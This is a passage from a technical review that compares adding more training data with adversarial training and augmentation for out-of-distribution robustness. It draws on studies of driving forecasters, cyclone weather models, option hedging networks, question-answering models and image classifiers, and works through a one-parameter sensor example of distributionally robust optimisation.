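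The gains began to flatten even on familiar data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that the loss may be nearing E, or that the examples overlap too much. They cut a new example from each 30-second recording every 1.5 seconds, so each recording yields about nine examples, which contain much less independent information than nine examples from separate recordings would.

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a study by Nvidia (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to an OOD test. The researchers trained networks to plan a car's own path from camera images, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They kept the training and test regions geographically separate but matched their mix of road types, daylight and speeds. More data improved the predicted paths for lane keeping, lane changes and turns. This supports adding recordings for use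 on new streets of a known kind, but it is little evidence about unfamiliar conditions, such as a first winter with snow.

### Time series from many fields

In *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024; a different Yao) report ID and OOD errors separately. They collected about 17 billion readings from 39 datasets in fields such as transport, climate and energy, and made subsets of 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion readings with similar diversity. Adding data therefore meant adding more of the same mix. The ID test used held-out parts of that mix, and the OOD test used series from separate public benchmarks.

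Error on both the ID and OOD series fell roughly as a power of the amount of data. Average percentage error fell faster on the OOD series, while negative log-likelihood, which scores the whole predicted range of outcomes and not just the central forecast, fell faster on the ID series.

Overconfidence could explain the disagreement, though Yao, Yang and colleagues did not test this. For a bell-shaped forecast with spread σ and error e, the negative log-likelihood is ln σ + e²/(2σ²), leaving out a constant. A forecast with an error of 2 and a spread of 2 scores 1.19. If extra data cuts the error to 1.6 but narrows the spread to 1, the central forecast is 20% better, but the score worsens to 1.28 because the forecast is now overconfident, with a spread too narrow for its error. The extra data might therefore suit users who need only a central forecast but not those who plan around the stated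 uncertainty.

The forecaster's design also affected the result. Moirai, a more elaborate model, did better than a plain network on ID data, but its OOD error fell less than the plain network's as the model grew. A design chosen for its score on familiar data may therefore improve less on unfamiliar data when given a larger budget.

### Collecting rare scenarios on purpose

In most of these experiments, the extra data followed whatever mix the source had. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) changed the mix in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They sorted real driving into 23 scenario types and trained networks to plan the car's own path. For two types with poor results, they increased the number of examples while keeping the whole training set at 2 million. The table gives the average displacement error for each type.

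| Scenario type | Examples in training | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change towards a side road | 4,972 → 7,218 → 21,836 | 0.788 → 0.711 → 0.529 |
| Side road to main highway | 643 → 1,485 → 2,569 | 0.786 → 0.653 → 0.593 |

About four times as many examples cut the error by 33% for one type and 25% for the other, the highway type. Zheng and colleagues found that average error over all types fell in proportion to the number of examples raised to the power −0.188, so doubling the whole dataset cuts it by about 12%. If that rule held for the highway type, matching the 25% reduction with ordinary recordings would take about 7 million more examples, instead of 1,926 chosen ones. This estimate is rough because the rule describes the average, and a rare type may improve at a different rate.

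Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, summarise the study as showing that adding rare scenarios works better than random sampling. The table supports this for the two chosen types. Zheng and colleagues do not report results for the other 21 types, but any harm to them was probably small because the chosen examples displaced less than 1% of the training set. Both chosen types were in the training data from the start, so the study tests performance on rare scenarios, not on ones missing from the training data.

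To test scenario types absent from the training data, Zheng and colleagues removed two: steering around an obstacle on a highway, and waiting to turn. With 50,000 examples of the other 21 types, the network did clearly worse on the missing types than on similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, the difference was considerably smaller, and the network did better on the highway obstacles than on some types it had trained on. They argue that the network combined high-speed driving, learned from one type, with steering around obstacles, learned at low speed from another. If so, recordings that together include every part of an unfamiliar scenario can help even if no single recording shows all of it.

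More random driving recordings may help least in the moments just before a crash. Jeon and colleagues trained driving policies on increasing numbers of Waymo scenes and found that the policy that imitated human drivers improved little after about 20,000. They then tested whether simple classifiers could predict nearby cars' future positions from the networks' internal values. With more data, the networks got better at ignoring distant cars, but in near-collisions, information about the dangerous car still appeared too late.

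### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Researchers can test the effect of missing extremes more cleanly in weather forecasting, because they can remove every strong storm from a global record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed these storms from the training data for FourCastNet, a neural network for global weather forecasting. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They trained the network on data from 1979 to 2015 and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

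One version was trained on all the data. Another was trained without any sample in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Storms with lower central pressure are stronger, so this removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, along with 25% of the data overall. A third version lost 25% of the data at random but kept every strong cyclone. Each version was trained five times, and each forecast was started from 51 slightly different estimates of the initial weather.

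The full and randomly reduced versions forecast the Category 5 cyclones about equally well, although both tended to underestimate their strength. The version without strong cyclones failed to forecast them, as the pressure in its storms barely dropped below 980 hectopascals, whereas Category 5 begins at about 970. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it would have forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, with no indication that the forecast was wrong.

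A quarter of the data made no visible difference when it contained no strong cyclones, but it made a decisive difference when it contained all of them. Ordinary test scores did not show this, because all three versions were about equally accurate on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to forecast strong storms in one region from strong storms elsewhere. They trained one model without strong cyclones from the Western Pacific and another without those from the North Atlantic, then tested each on Category 5 storms in the region where strong cyclones had been removed. Both models predicted that every storm would intensify, and many of the forecast pressures were well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the model trained without strong cyclones from that region did about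 as well as the one trained on all the data. It did worse overall, perhaps because it had fewer intense cyclones to learn from.

Storms from outside the tropics did not help. The version that failed had trained on many of them with pressures below 988 hectopascals, but different physics drives these storms, and their winds relate to pressure differently. More varied data helped when they included the same process in another place, but not when they merely included equally extreme values. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines the same idea using Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024.

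These results come from one model and one kind of extreme. Sun and colleagues expect other models to behave similarly but have not shown it. Pangu-Weather, another neural network, has a comparable weakness on rare paths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that it predicts cyclone tracks better than conventional physics-based models overall, but worse than them on typhoons that turn suddenly.

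Newer models do well on cyclones in general. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 cyclones. Two were operational models, and their advantage over a leading physics-based system was larger near cyclones than across the globe. Their training data still included strong storms, however, so this does not contradict the result for FourCastNet. Targeted data may have helped the system described in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, which was trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as global weather. It gives over a day more warning of a storm's track than the best global models and predicts intensity better than specialised regional ones. The system differs from its rivals in other ways too, so the database may not account for all of the improvement.

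No one can collect original data on a storm that has never occurred anywhere. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, generate such storms with a search much like an adversary's, using gradients from a weather model to find small changes in the initial conditions that lead to an extreme outcome. They changed Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which moved north over the Atlantic, into a storm that turned west towards the United States like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. They propose using these storms as training data, among other uses. As with other simulated futures, the weather model's errors about storms of that strength would carry over to a forecaster trained on them.

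## Do comparisons outside forecasting agree?

The large studies of recorded data left out adversarial training, and the lane-change study tested only one amount of added data. Researchers in finance, language and image recognition have run some of the missing comparisons on other kinds of models.

### Hedging at five data sizes

A bank that sells a call option has to pay the buyer if a share ends above an agreed price. The bank can hedge this risk by holding some of the shares and adjusting the number as the price moves. He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, trained neural networks to choose how much to hold at each date, given the market so far. They simulated the price paths, so they could compare ordinary and adversarial training on sets of 5,000 to 100,000 paths.

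Their adversary alters the paths under a shared limit. If dₙ is the largest change to path n at any date, the changes to all N paths must satisfy

( (1/N) · Σₙ dₙᵖ )^(1/p) ≤ δ

With two paths, p = 2 and δ = 0.1, the adversary can move both paths by 0.1, or move one by 0.14 and leave the other unchanged. So it can make larger changes to the paths where they do the most damage, which a separate limit for each path would not allow.

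The main experiment used the Heston model, in which the size of a share's price swings varies at random. The table shows the mean loss on a million new paths from the same model. The loss is an average over the worst outcomes.

| Training paths | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6.21 | 2.86 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 2.55 |
| 20,000 | 2.20 | 2.11 |
| 50,000 | 1.977 | 1.971 |
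| 100,000 | 1.950 | 1.947 |

A team with 5,000 paths could train adversarially and reach 2.86, or double its data and reach 3.00. These results are roughly equal, given how much they varied between training subsets. With 10,000 paths, doubling the data is clearly better (2.20, against 2.55 for adversarial training). By 100,000 paths, adversarial training makes almost no difference, though it takes about ten times as much computing.

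The gain from adversarial training also depends on the problem. In the simpler Black-Scholes model, where the size of the price swings is constant, the loss with 5,000 paths was 2.414 with ordinary training and 2.411 with adversarial training.

All of these tests are in-distribution. For a mild out-of-distribution test, He et al. randomly changed the Heston model's parameters by up to 10% and simulated another million paths. They report the results only as a plot, which shows much the same pattern. Adversarial training has a large advantage at 5,000 paths and very little at 100,000.

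### Hedging in a different market

In another experiment, He and colleagues tested a larger change of market. For each of five companies, they built a "fixed" simulator from about a year of share prices and a "varied" one whose parameters ranged over all the values they had estimated from 2008 to 2020. The table gives losses in the varied market, averaged here over the five companies.

| Training | 5,000 paths | 100,000 paths |
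|---|---|---|
| Fixed market, ordinary | 0.568 | 0.638 |
| Fixed market, adversarial | 0.520 | 0.545 |
| Varied market, ordinary | 0.424 | 0.316 |
| Varied market, adversarial | 0.391 | 0.262 |

For networks trained on the fixed market, this is an OOD test, and more data from the same source did not help. With ordinary training, the loss rose for four of the five companies as paths were added, which is similar to what Agarwal and colleagues found with lane changes. Most of the rise in He and colleagues' test came between 5,000 and 10,000 paths, and after that the average loss stayed roughly level. One possible reason for the rise is that a network with few examples learns a cruder strategy that depends less on the details of one market, but He and colleagues did not test this.

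Adversarial training reduced the loss in the varied market, and its advantage over ordinary training was larger with 100,000 paths than with 5,000. But ordinary training on 5,000 paths from the varied market did better than adversarial training on 100,000 paths from the fixed one. The networks trained on the varied market were therefore tested on familiar conditions. If a team can collect data that match the conditions it will face, this experiment supports doing so before trying adversarial training.

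The ranking changed when He and colleagues tested the networks on real share prices, using 300 overlapping 30-day windows from March 2020 to September 2021. Adversarial training on the fixed market had the lowest loss for every company, 8% to 42% below ordinary training on the same market. Ordinary training on the varied market did worse than on the fixed one for four of the five companies, and adding an adversary made it slightly worse still. He and colleagues suggest that the varied simulator included conditions that no longer applied. The windows cover a single unusual period, so the results are weak evidence about markets in general, but they do show that training on a more varied market can increase loss.

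He et al. chose the size of the attack, δ, by testing on held-out paths from the training distribution. The best value fell from 0.5 with 5,000 paths to 0.005 with 100,000. A larger δ might have worked better in a changed market, but worse in the familiar one.

The hedging experiments included no random-noise control, so random changes to the price paths might have produced part of the gain. Hedging also avoids the problem of missing futures in generated driving scenarios, because after the adversary changes a price path, the profit or loss can be calculated from the new prices.

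### Asking people to fool a model

In language research, people can write the adversarial examples. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran a randomised experiment on models that find answers to questions in a passage of text. They asked some workers to write questions that a language model, either BERT or ELECTRA, would get wrong, and others to write questions with no model involved. Each group supplied the same number of questions per passage.

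Training on the adversarial questions improved accuracy on adversarial test questions. But on 12 test sets from other sources, the models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse than those trained on ordinary ones. This larger experiment, which used equal amounts of each kind of data, found the opposite of the lane-change result.

The workers had only one round, against a model that did not change. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues tested whether more rounds would help. Their models judged whether a sentence follows from a passage. To make 20 rounds practical, they used only ten passages and collected 550 sentences per round. One group of workers wrote without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model retrained after every round. Other workers checked the labels.

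Researchers wrote the test's roughly 1,000 sentences about the same ten passages, without trying to fool a model. For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best accuracy. By round 20, data from the retrained-model group gave 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than ordinary data, which implies an error rate of about 16% instead of 21%. Accuracy with data written against the fixed model fell between the two.

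The number of rounds may matter because workers in a single round tend to find the same few weaknesses, and a small set of hard, unusual examples can be difficult to learn from. Once the model has been retrained on those examples, the same tricks stop working and the workers have to look for others. The data are consistent with this explanation. Sentences written against the retrained model were the least similar to one another, and their grammar became more complex over the rounds, while in the other two groups it stayed about the same.

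However, the two studies also used different kinds of test. After 20 rounds, each of the ten passages had around 700 training sentences, so Wallace and colleagues' main test was close to in-distribution. On two datasets built from other texts, all three groups' models were about as accurate as the model they had started from. Many rounds of adversarial data improved results on familiar passages, but neither study found a general advantage on unfamiliar text.

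An adversarial example cost about twice as much to collect as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still consider adversarial examples better value, because accuracy with ordinary examples soon levelled off. The adversarial examples also helped a newer model, ALBERT, though by less. It made 16% fewer errors when trained on them than on ordinary examples, compared with 26% fewer for the original model. This is encouraging for a team that expects to replace its forecasting model and wants to keep its adversarial scenarios.

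For forecasting, these results are a reason to regenerate adversarial scenarios as the forecaster improves, as the lane-change study did. They also suggest that one round may be too few to judge the method, although a single search did improve results on OOD scenes in Agarwal and Chinchali's camera experiments.

### How many images an alteration is worth

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured augmentation in units of original data. They trained image classifiers on different numbers of small photographs from a collection called CINIC-10, with and without altered copies, and fitted a curve to each set of accuracies. If f_ref(x) is the accuracy with x unaltered images and f_aug(x) the accuracy with x images plus augmentation, the augmentation is worth

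f_ref⁻¹( f_aug(x) ) − x

extra images. The first term is the number of unaltered images needed to match the augmented classifier. For example, 48,000 photographs with random flips and crops gave the accuracy of about 182,000 unaltered ones, so the augmentation was worth about 134,000 images. As a ratio, the exchange rate was 3.79.

The table gives this ratio for three kinds of alteration, each applied to 48,000 images. The slightly shifted test photographs came from a similar collection with different image processing. The corrupted ones had distortions such as blur. TrivialAug picks a random alteration from a list of 14. The largest unaltered training set had 192,000 images, so values of 4 or more are extrapolations.

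| Alteration | Same source | Slight shift | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 3.79 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| TrivialAug with flips and crops | 4.00 | 7.60 | No finite rate |
| Blur | 0.76 | 1.40 | No finite rate |

The exchange rate can rise on unfamiliar data even when the augmentation helps less, because original data also become less useful. Suppose the error on familiar images is 10 + 100/√N per cent, where N is the number of training images in thousands. With 25,000 images, the error is 30%. An augmentation that cuts it to 20% is worth four times the data, since 100,000 images would do the same. Suppose the error on unfamiliar images is 30 + 50/√N per cent, which is 40% with 25,000 images. If the augmentation cuts it to 32%, the improvement is 8 points rather than 10, but matching it would take 625,000 original images, or 25 times the data. If the augmentation cuts the error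 to 28%, no number of original images can match it, because that curve never falls below 30%. The table lists this case as "no finite rate", which relies on the fitted curve being right far beyond the data.

A high exchange rate therefore partly reflects how little more data from the same source would help, and it doesn't show how much recording more varied data would help.

The augmentation also has to suit the shift between training and test data. Blurring the training images made the classifier slightly worse on ordinary photographs but much better on corrupted ones, some of which were blurred. Flips and crops helped on ordinary photographs, where they were worth 134,000 images, but hurt on corrupted ones, where training on 48,000 photographs with them did no better than training on 12,000 without them. In Agarwal and Chinchali's experiments too, the adversary could make the same kinds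 of changes to obstacles as those found in the OOD scenes.

Geiping and colleagues applied these alterations at random, without searching for the ones hardest for the classifier, so none of them is adversarial. In the lane-change study, the alterations would belong with the random-noise control. Their success shows that well-chosen random alterations can compete strongly with adversarial ones.

### Added datasets, augmentation and filtering

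*Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) compared more varied data with augmentation on three tasks. It also tested filtering, which discards the 90% of examples that are easiest for simple models. The table gives average accuracy (%) on out-of-distribution tests.

| Task | Original data | Added datasets | Augmentation | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 61.7 | 63.3 | 63.1 | 65.8 |
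| Question answering | 32.9 | 42.7 | 32.4 | 21.4 |
| Recognising digits | 46.0 | 47.4 | 53.2 | 33.7 |

Adding datasets helped on every task, but by very different amounts. In question answering, adding five datasets raised accuracy on all six OOD tests. In digit recognition, adding another set of handwritten digits left accuracy on photographs of house numbers almost unchanged, at 33.9%. The benefit depended heavily on what the added data contained, as it did with driving data from different cities.

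Only the augmentation for digits was adversarial. It searched for changes to the images that increased the classifier's loss, and it raised accuracy on house numbers to 42.6%, higher than with added data. A method that altered textures and colours at random reached 55.0% on house numbers and averaged 68.7% on the three OOD tests, against 53.2% for the adversarial method. The random method also trained the classifier to give the same answer for different versions of an image, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing changes adversarially. Gokhale and colleagues also don't report matching the number of examples between methods, which makes the smaller gaps in the table hard to interpret.

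In the same models, added datasets improved resistance to attack for both language tasks but not for digits, while augmentation improved it for all three. In question answering, augmentation raised accuracy on altered questions from 59.5% to 60.5% but slightly lowered OOD accuracy, so better resistance to attack does not guarantee better OOD accuracy.

Filtering reduced resistance to attack on every task. It raised OOD accuracy only for language inference, where accuracy on ordinary test data fell from 89.6% to 62.6%. Discarding easy cases to train on hard ones is therefore risky. GALTraj, which generates variants of scenes a forecaster gets wrong, avoids this by keeping a minimum weight on older training data.

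The language and image studies are from 2021 and 2022 and used models far smaller than current ones, so the effects may be larger or smaller today.

### Why a history is not like a photograph

Blurring a photograph of a cat does not change its correct label, but a large change to a car's history can make the recorded future wrong. Only some changes to a driving scenario avoid this problem. Adding sensor noise does not alter the real future, and rotating a scene works if the map and the future are rotated with it. The image results are therefore most relevant when a forecaster has to cope with a new sensor, and much less relevant when it has to cope with new driving habits.

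Classifiers and forecasters also produce different kinds of answers. A classifier shown corrupted photographs still chooses among the same ten categories, but a forecaster trained on cars travelling at up to 35 metres per second must predict longer movements than any in its training data when a car travels at 45. Recognising a distorted version of something familiar is easier than extending a rule to larger values, and success at one is poor evidence of success at the other.

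The language studies suggest one way to get adversarial scenarios in which the recorded future is what a person actually did. Volunteers in a driving simulator, like those who produced the lane-change data, could see the forecaster's predictions and try to prove them wrong while still driving safely. But people who are trying to be unpredictable drive differently from people on everyday trips, so a forecaster trained on many such recordings could predict erratic maneuvers too often for ordinary drivers.

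## Why can gains on familiar and unfamiliar scenarios diverge?

When Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on more recordings from one source, its error fell on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets. In the lane-change study, added data slightly improved forecasts on familiar scenarios but worsened them on unfamiliar ones. Results for adversarial training are equally mixed. A forecasting model with one adjustable number can reproduce most of these patterns, and its errors can be worked out by hand.

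### Three parts of an OOD error

Suppose a team trains a forecaster on a limited number of scenarios and tests it on a different distribution. Its average error there has three parts:

OOD error = irreducible error + estimation error + shift term

The irreducible error is the lowest error any forecaster could reach on the test distribution with the same inputs. It exists because past data never fully determine the future. The shift term is the extra error that would remain if the team trained on unlimited data from the original source. The estimation error is what the limited sample adds to the other two.

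More same-source data reduces only the estimation error. To reduce the shift term, the team has to change the training data, for instance by adding more varied recordings, or change the training objective, as adversarial training does. A flexible enough forecaster has no shift term on an in-distribution (ID) test, so recordings that remove nearly all of its avoidable error on that test may remove little of its avoidable error on unfamiliar scenarios.

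### A forecaster with a noisy sensor

Let x be the true state of a car, such as its speed relative to the average, scaled to have a variance of 1. The future value is

y = 0.9x + u

where u is random and has a variance of 0.19. The forecaster receives only a reading, r = x + e, in which the sensor noise e has variance s. It multiplies the reading by w, so its forecast is wr. If x, u and e are independent and average zero, the mean squared error is

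(0.9 − w)² + s·w² + 0.19

The first term comes from scaling the state wrongly and the second from passing sensor noise into the forecast. Raising w toward 0.9 reduces the first term but increases the second. Their sum is smallest at w = 0.9/(1 + s).

Suppose the sensor noise has a variance of 0.1 in training and 0.5 in the OOD test. Unlimited original data gives w = 0.818, with an ID error of 0.264 and an OOD error of 0.531. The best w for the noisier sensor is 0.6, which would lower the OOD error to 0.460. If all the variables follow bell curves, no forecaster can do better from one reading, so 0.460 is the irreducible error and the remaining 0.071 is the shift term. Yao and colleagues cite this kind of shift in explaining the poor transfer from Waymo to Argoverse 2.

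With n recordings and ordinary least squares, the average OOD error in this example is

0.531 + 0.36/(n − 2)

The average OOD error is 0.576 with 10 recordings, 0.551 with 20 and 0.535 with 100. More same-source data therefore lowers the error slightly, towards a floor of 0.531.

A single training run can differ from the average. With 10 recordings, nearly half of all runs happen to produce a w between 0.382 and 0.818, and these forecasters do better on the OOD test than one trained on unlimited data. The average error is still higher with 10 recordings because the remaining runs do worse. Similar luck could also explain why added data hurt performance in the lane-change study.

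The average w can also rise with more data if the training method favours small weights when data are scarce. Suppose training adds a penalty of 8w² to the sum of squared errors. With 20 recordings, w averages about 0.59, and with 200 it averages about 0.79, because the penalty matters less when there are more data. The ID error falls from about 0.33 to 0.27, while the OOD error rises from about 0.47 to 0.52. The penalty had kept w lower in the small sample, which happened to suit the noisier sensor. The same effect could account for the rise in He and colleagues' hedging losses.

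### Adding an adversary

Now let an adversary shift each reading by δ at a cost of 2δ², while the future stays fixed. If the original forecast misses by m = y − wr, the adversary maximises

(m − wδ)² − 2δ²

The maximum is at δ = −wm/(2 − w²), provided that w² is below 2. Substituting this value gives 2m²/(2 − w²), so on average

robust loss = ordinary loss × 2/(2 − w²)

The multiplier is 1 when w is zero and 1.50 when w is 0.818, so training now leads to a smaller w. The robust loss is lowest where 0.9w² − 3.2w + 1.8 = 0, which gives w = 0.701. With unlimited original data, the adversarially trained forecaster has an ID error of 0.279, slightly worse than the 0.264 from ordinary training. Its OOD error is 0.475, well below the floor of 0.531 for ordinary training.

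Adversarial training acts like ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) describes this connection as well established for linear models.

Random noise would have the same effect here. Adding noise of variance 0.185 to every training reading also gives w = 0.701, and adding noise of variance 0.4 gives the ideal 0.6. Targeting the perturbations has no advantage because the forecaster has only one input to perturb. More varied data would work about equally well. If half of the recordings came from the noisier sensor, training would give w = 0.692 and an OOD error of 0.473.

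The results depend on the test. The table covers three strengths of adversary (a lower penalty makes the adversary stronger) and two further tests, one with a perfect sensor and one with the original sensor noise but more widely varying states, with a variance of 4.

| Training | w | Familiar test | Noisier sensor | Perfect sensor | Wider range of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.818 | 0.264 | 0.531 | 0.197 | 0.284 |
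| Penalty 2 | 0.701 | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.230 | 0.398 |
| Penalty 1 | 0.566 | 0.334 | 0.462 | 0.302 | 0.669 |
| Penalty 0.5 | 0.370 | 0.485 | 0.540 | 0.471 | 1.329 |

Adversarial training does worse when the sensor is perfect, 0.230 against 0.197, because it trained the forecaster to give less weight to readings that have become more reliable. At a penalty of 2, it helps only when the test noise variance is above about 0.185, nearly twice the training value.

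Adversarial training does more harm when the states cover a wider range. The relation between state and future is unchanged, but a larger share of each reading is signal, so the best w rises to 0.878. Adversarial training lowered w instead, which makes the error 40% higher than without it. This test is more like the fast lane changes than the noisy test is, but adversarial training did well on the fast lane changes. The one-parameter example therefore cannot explain that result, which may depend on how a neural network extends its forecasts to faster cars.

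### What the guarantee covers

Distributionally robust optimisation is the theory behind the penalised form of adversarial training. It looks for the forecaster whose worst average error is lowest over a whole set of distributions near the training distribution P₀:

min over θ: max over P with D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ: E_P[ L ]

Here D is a distance between distributions and ρ is the size of the set. A common choice for D is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of moving the examples of one distribution until they match the other. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) use the following relation:

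worst error within ρ = min over λ ≥ 0 of ( λρ + average robust loss with penalty λ )

Any value of λ therefore gives an upper limit on the error for every distribution in the set. In the sensor example, the average robust loss is 0.370 when λ = 2, so the limit is 0.370 + 2ρ. The adversary changes the readings by a mean squared distance of 0.060. When ρ = 0.060, the limit is 0.490, and the adversary's distribution reaches it.

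The distances to the two sensor tests follow from how much readings vary among scenarios with the same future. This variance is 0.29 in training, 0.69 with the noisier sensor and 0.19 with the perfect one. Stretching or squeezing the spread of readings turns the training distribution into each test distribution with the least change, which gives distances of (√0.69 − √0.29)² = 0.085 for the noisier sensor and 0.011 for the perfect one. The set of size 0.060 therefore includes the perfect-sensor test but not the noisier-sensor test.

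Yet adversarial training helped with the noisier sensor and hurt with the perfect one. Both results are consistent with the theory, which limits the error on each distribution in the set but doesn't guarantee a lower error than ordinary training on each one. With the perfect sensor, the error was 0.230, far below the limit of 0.490. That limit doesn't apply to distributions outside the set, though the forecaster may still do well on them.

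For the guarantee to hold for neural networks, Sinha and colleagues also require a loss that changes smoothly with the input and a penalty large enough to make the adversary's search easy. The large penalty restricts the method to small or moderate shifts. They prove that finding the worst change for a network of ReLU units is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for all cases. The guarantee must also allow for sampling error when the training set is limited. Their training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

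### Why a real shift may lie outside the set

To keep each altered history paired with its recorded future, Sinha and colleagues assign an infinite cost to any change in the outcome. A test distribution is therefore infinitely far from the training data unless it has exactly the same mix of futures. The test with a wider range of states fails this condition because its futures also vary more. A test on faster cars also fails, because a car at 45 metres per second travels 90 metres in two seconds, while a car limited to 35 can travel at most 70. No value of ρ, however large, brings either test into the set.

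A team could let the adversary change futures as well, with a finite penalty. The set would then contain many combinations of history and future that no driver would produce, and the forecaster would have to be robust to all of them.

Even when the distance is finite, nobody knows it before deployment. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) add altered images to the training set in rounds. They measure distance in the network's internal features instead of pixels, so a small distance can allow a visible change such as added colour. Because they don't know how far the test images will be from the training data, they train several classifiers for different distances and use the most confident one for each test image. Their method improved the classification of unfamiliar digits and, in a separate task, the labelling of street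 scenes in other seasons and weather. A forecaster that returns a single trajectory has no confidence score for choosing between models this way, and one that does report confidence may be overconfident on unfamiliar scenarios.

The size of the set also involves a trade-off. Earlier theory mostly limited the error on the training distribution or on the worst distribution in the set. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, instead study the error on one particular shifted distribution. In outline, their limits on the excess error are

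ordinary training: L × (distance from source to target) + sampling and other terms

robust training: L × (distance from the set to the target) + penalty for caution + sampling and other terms

where L measures how quickly the loss can change as an example moves. A larger set reduces the distance that remains but raises the penalty for caution. These are upper limits on the error, so a lower limit for robust training does not prove a lower error. They also note that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible without some information about the shift. In their analysis, knowing its size favours a robust set of that size. When a team knows only the direction, and greatly underestimates the size, another method can do better. That method accepts a somewhat higher loss on the source data and minimises how quickly the loss can grow as the distribution moves away.

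Experiments on images suggest that natural shifts are often larger than the changes ordinary adversarial training covers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, compared ordinary and adversarial training on four collections whose test images differ in style or background. Average accuracy was 71.1% with ordinary training and 71.2% with adversarial training. On one collection, NICO, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 68.2%, though the spread between runs was about 2 points. They argue that a change of background is much larger than the invisible alterations usually used in adversarial training.

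Size is only part of the difficulty, because weather and lighting also change many parts of an image together. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) point out in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* that a limit on the change to each pixel cannot describe this. They train a generator to make changes such as turning a clear image into a snowy one, then let the adversary choose among its outputs. Accuracy improved by as much as 20 to 30 percentage points over leading classifiers. But when nobody can write the variation as a formula, the generator has to learn it from images of both conditions. This requires images from the unfamiliar condition, which need no labels, or images from another dataset with the same kind of change. The generator for the runway images had likewise already trained on night scenes.

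An adversary can also stay closer to natural data. Alterations to single pixels often look like noise that cameras rarely produce, so a classifier trained on them may learn to resist changes it will seldom encounter. *Improving Model Generalization by On-manifold Adversarial Augmentation in the Frequency Domain* (Liu, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) therefore alters only the wave-like components that are already strong in each image. Compared with an earlier adversarial method, this improved one network's results by 0.9% on ordinary photographs and 8.0% on corrupted ones. The paper's theory covers test distributions within a set distance. It excludes cases where a misleading correlation changes or entirely new features appear, which would probably include a new driving culture or an unseen type of junction.

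### How either option can do harm

More data from the same source can make a forecaster worse on unfamiliar scenarios by teaching it cues that hold only in that source. For example, one city's road markings may create a weak link between lane position and turning that is absent or reversed elsewhere. Suppose the correlation is 0.1. The random error in an estimated correlation is roughly 1/√n, or 0.14 with 50 scenarios, so the forecaster can hardly detect the link. With 5,000 scenarios, the random error falls to 0.014 and the link is clear. Using it lowers the forecasting error on familiar scenarios but raises it on unfamiliar ones.

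An adversary can reduce the forecaster's reliance on a cue if it is allowed to alter that cue and its changes are large enough to erase or reverse it. If it alters only the history, training may shift the forecaster's reliance onto the map, which is useful unless road layouts stop being a good guide, when it becomes harmful.

Wang, Wang and colleagues use the example of cows photographed mostly on grass and camels mostly in deserts. An adversary that changes each image separately doesn't distinguish the animal from the background. Their method instead applies the same change, or a mixture of a few changes, to all the images from one setting, because backgrounds also recur within a setting. On standard tests, this did better than either ordinary or image-by-image adversarial training. For trajectories, the equivalent might be one sensor error shared by every history from a town, rather than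 a separate distortion in each. None of the forecasting studies described so far tried this.

Adversarial training can make a forecaster too cautious. In the sensor example, an adversary with a penalty of 0.5 makes the forecaster nearly ignore its readings. Its error with the noisier sensor is then 0.540, worse than with no adversary, even though caution should help with this kind of shift. Choosing the adversary's strength on familiar data would not solve the problem, because the forecaster trained without an adversary always does best on the familiar test in this example. Varied recordings can also cause too much caution. Forecasters trained partly on a very noisy sensor will underuse the readings of a clean one. Similarly, He and colleagues' hedging networks did worse on real prices after training on a market more varied than the real one.

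An altered history can end up paired with the wrong future, as in the edited scene with a stopped car. The same would happen in the sensor example if the adversary changed the car's real speed and not just the reading. A car faster by δ has a future that differs by 0.9δ, so training on the old future would make the forecaster underestimate the effect of speed. Recordings can also contain wrong futures when perception software confuses two vehicles.

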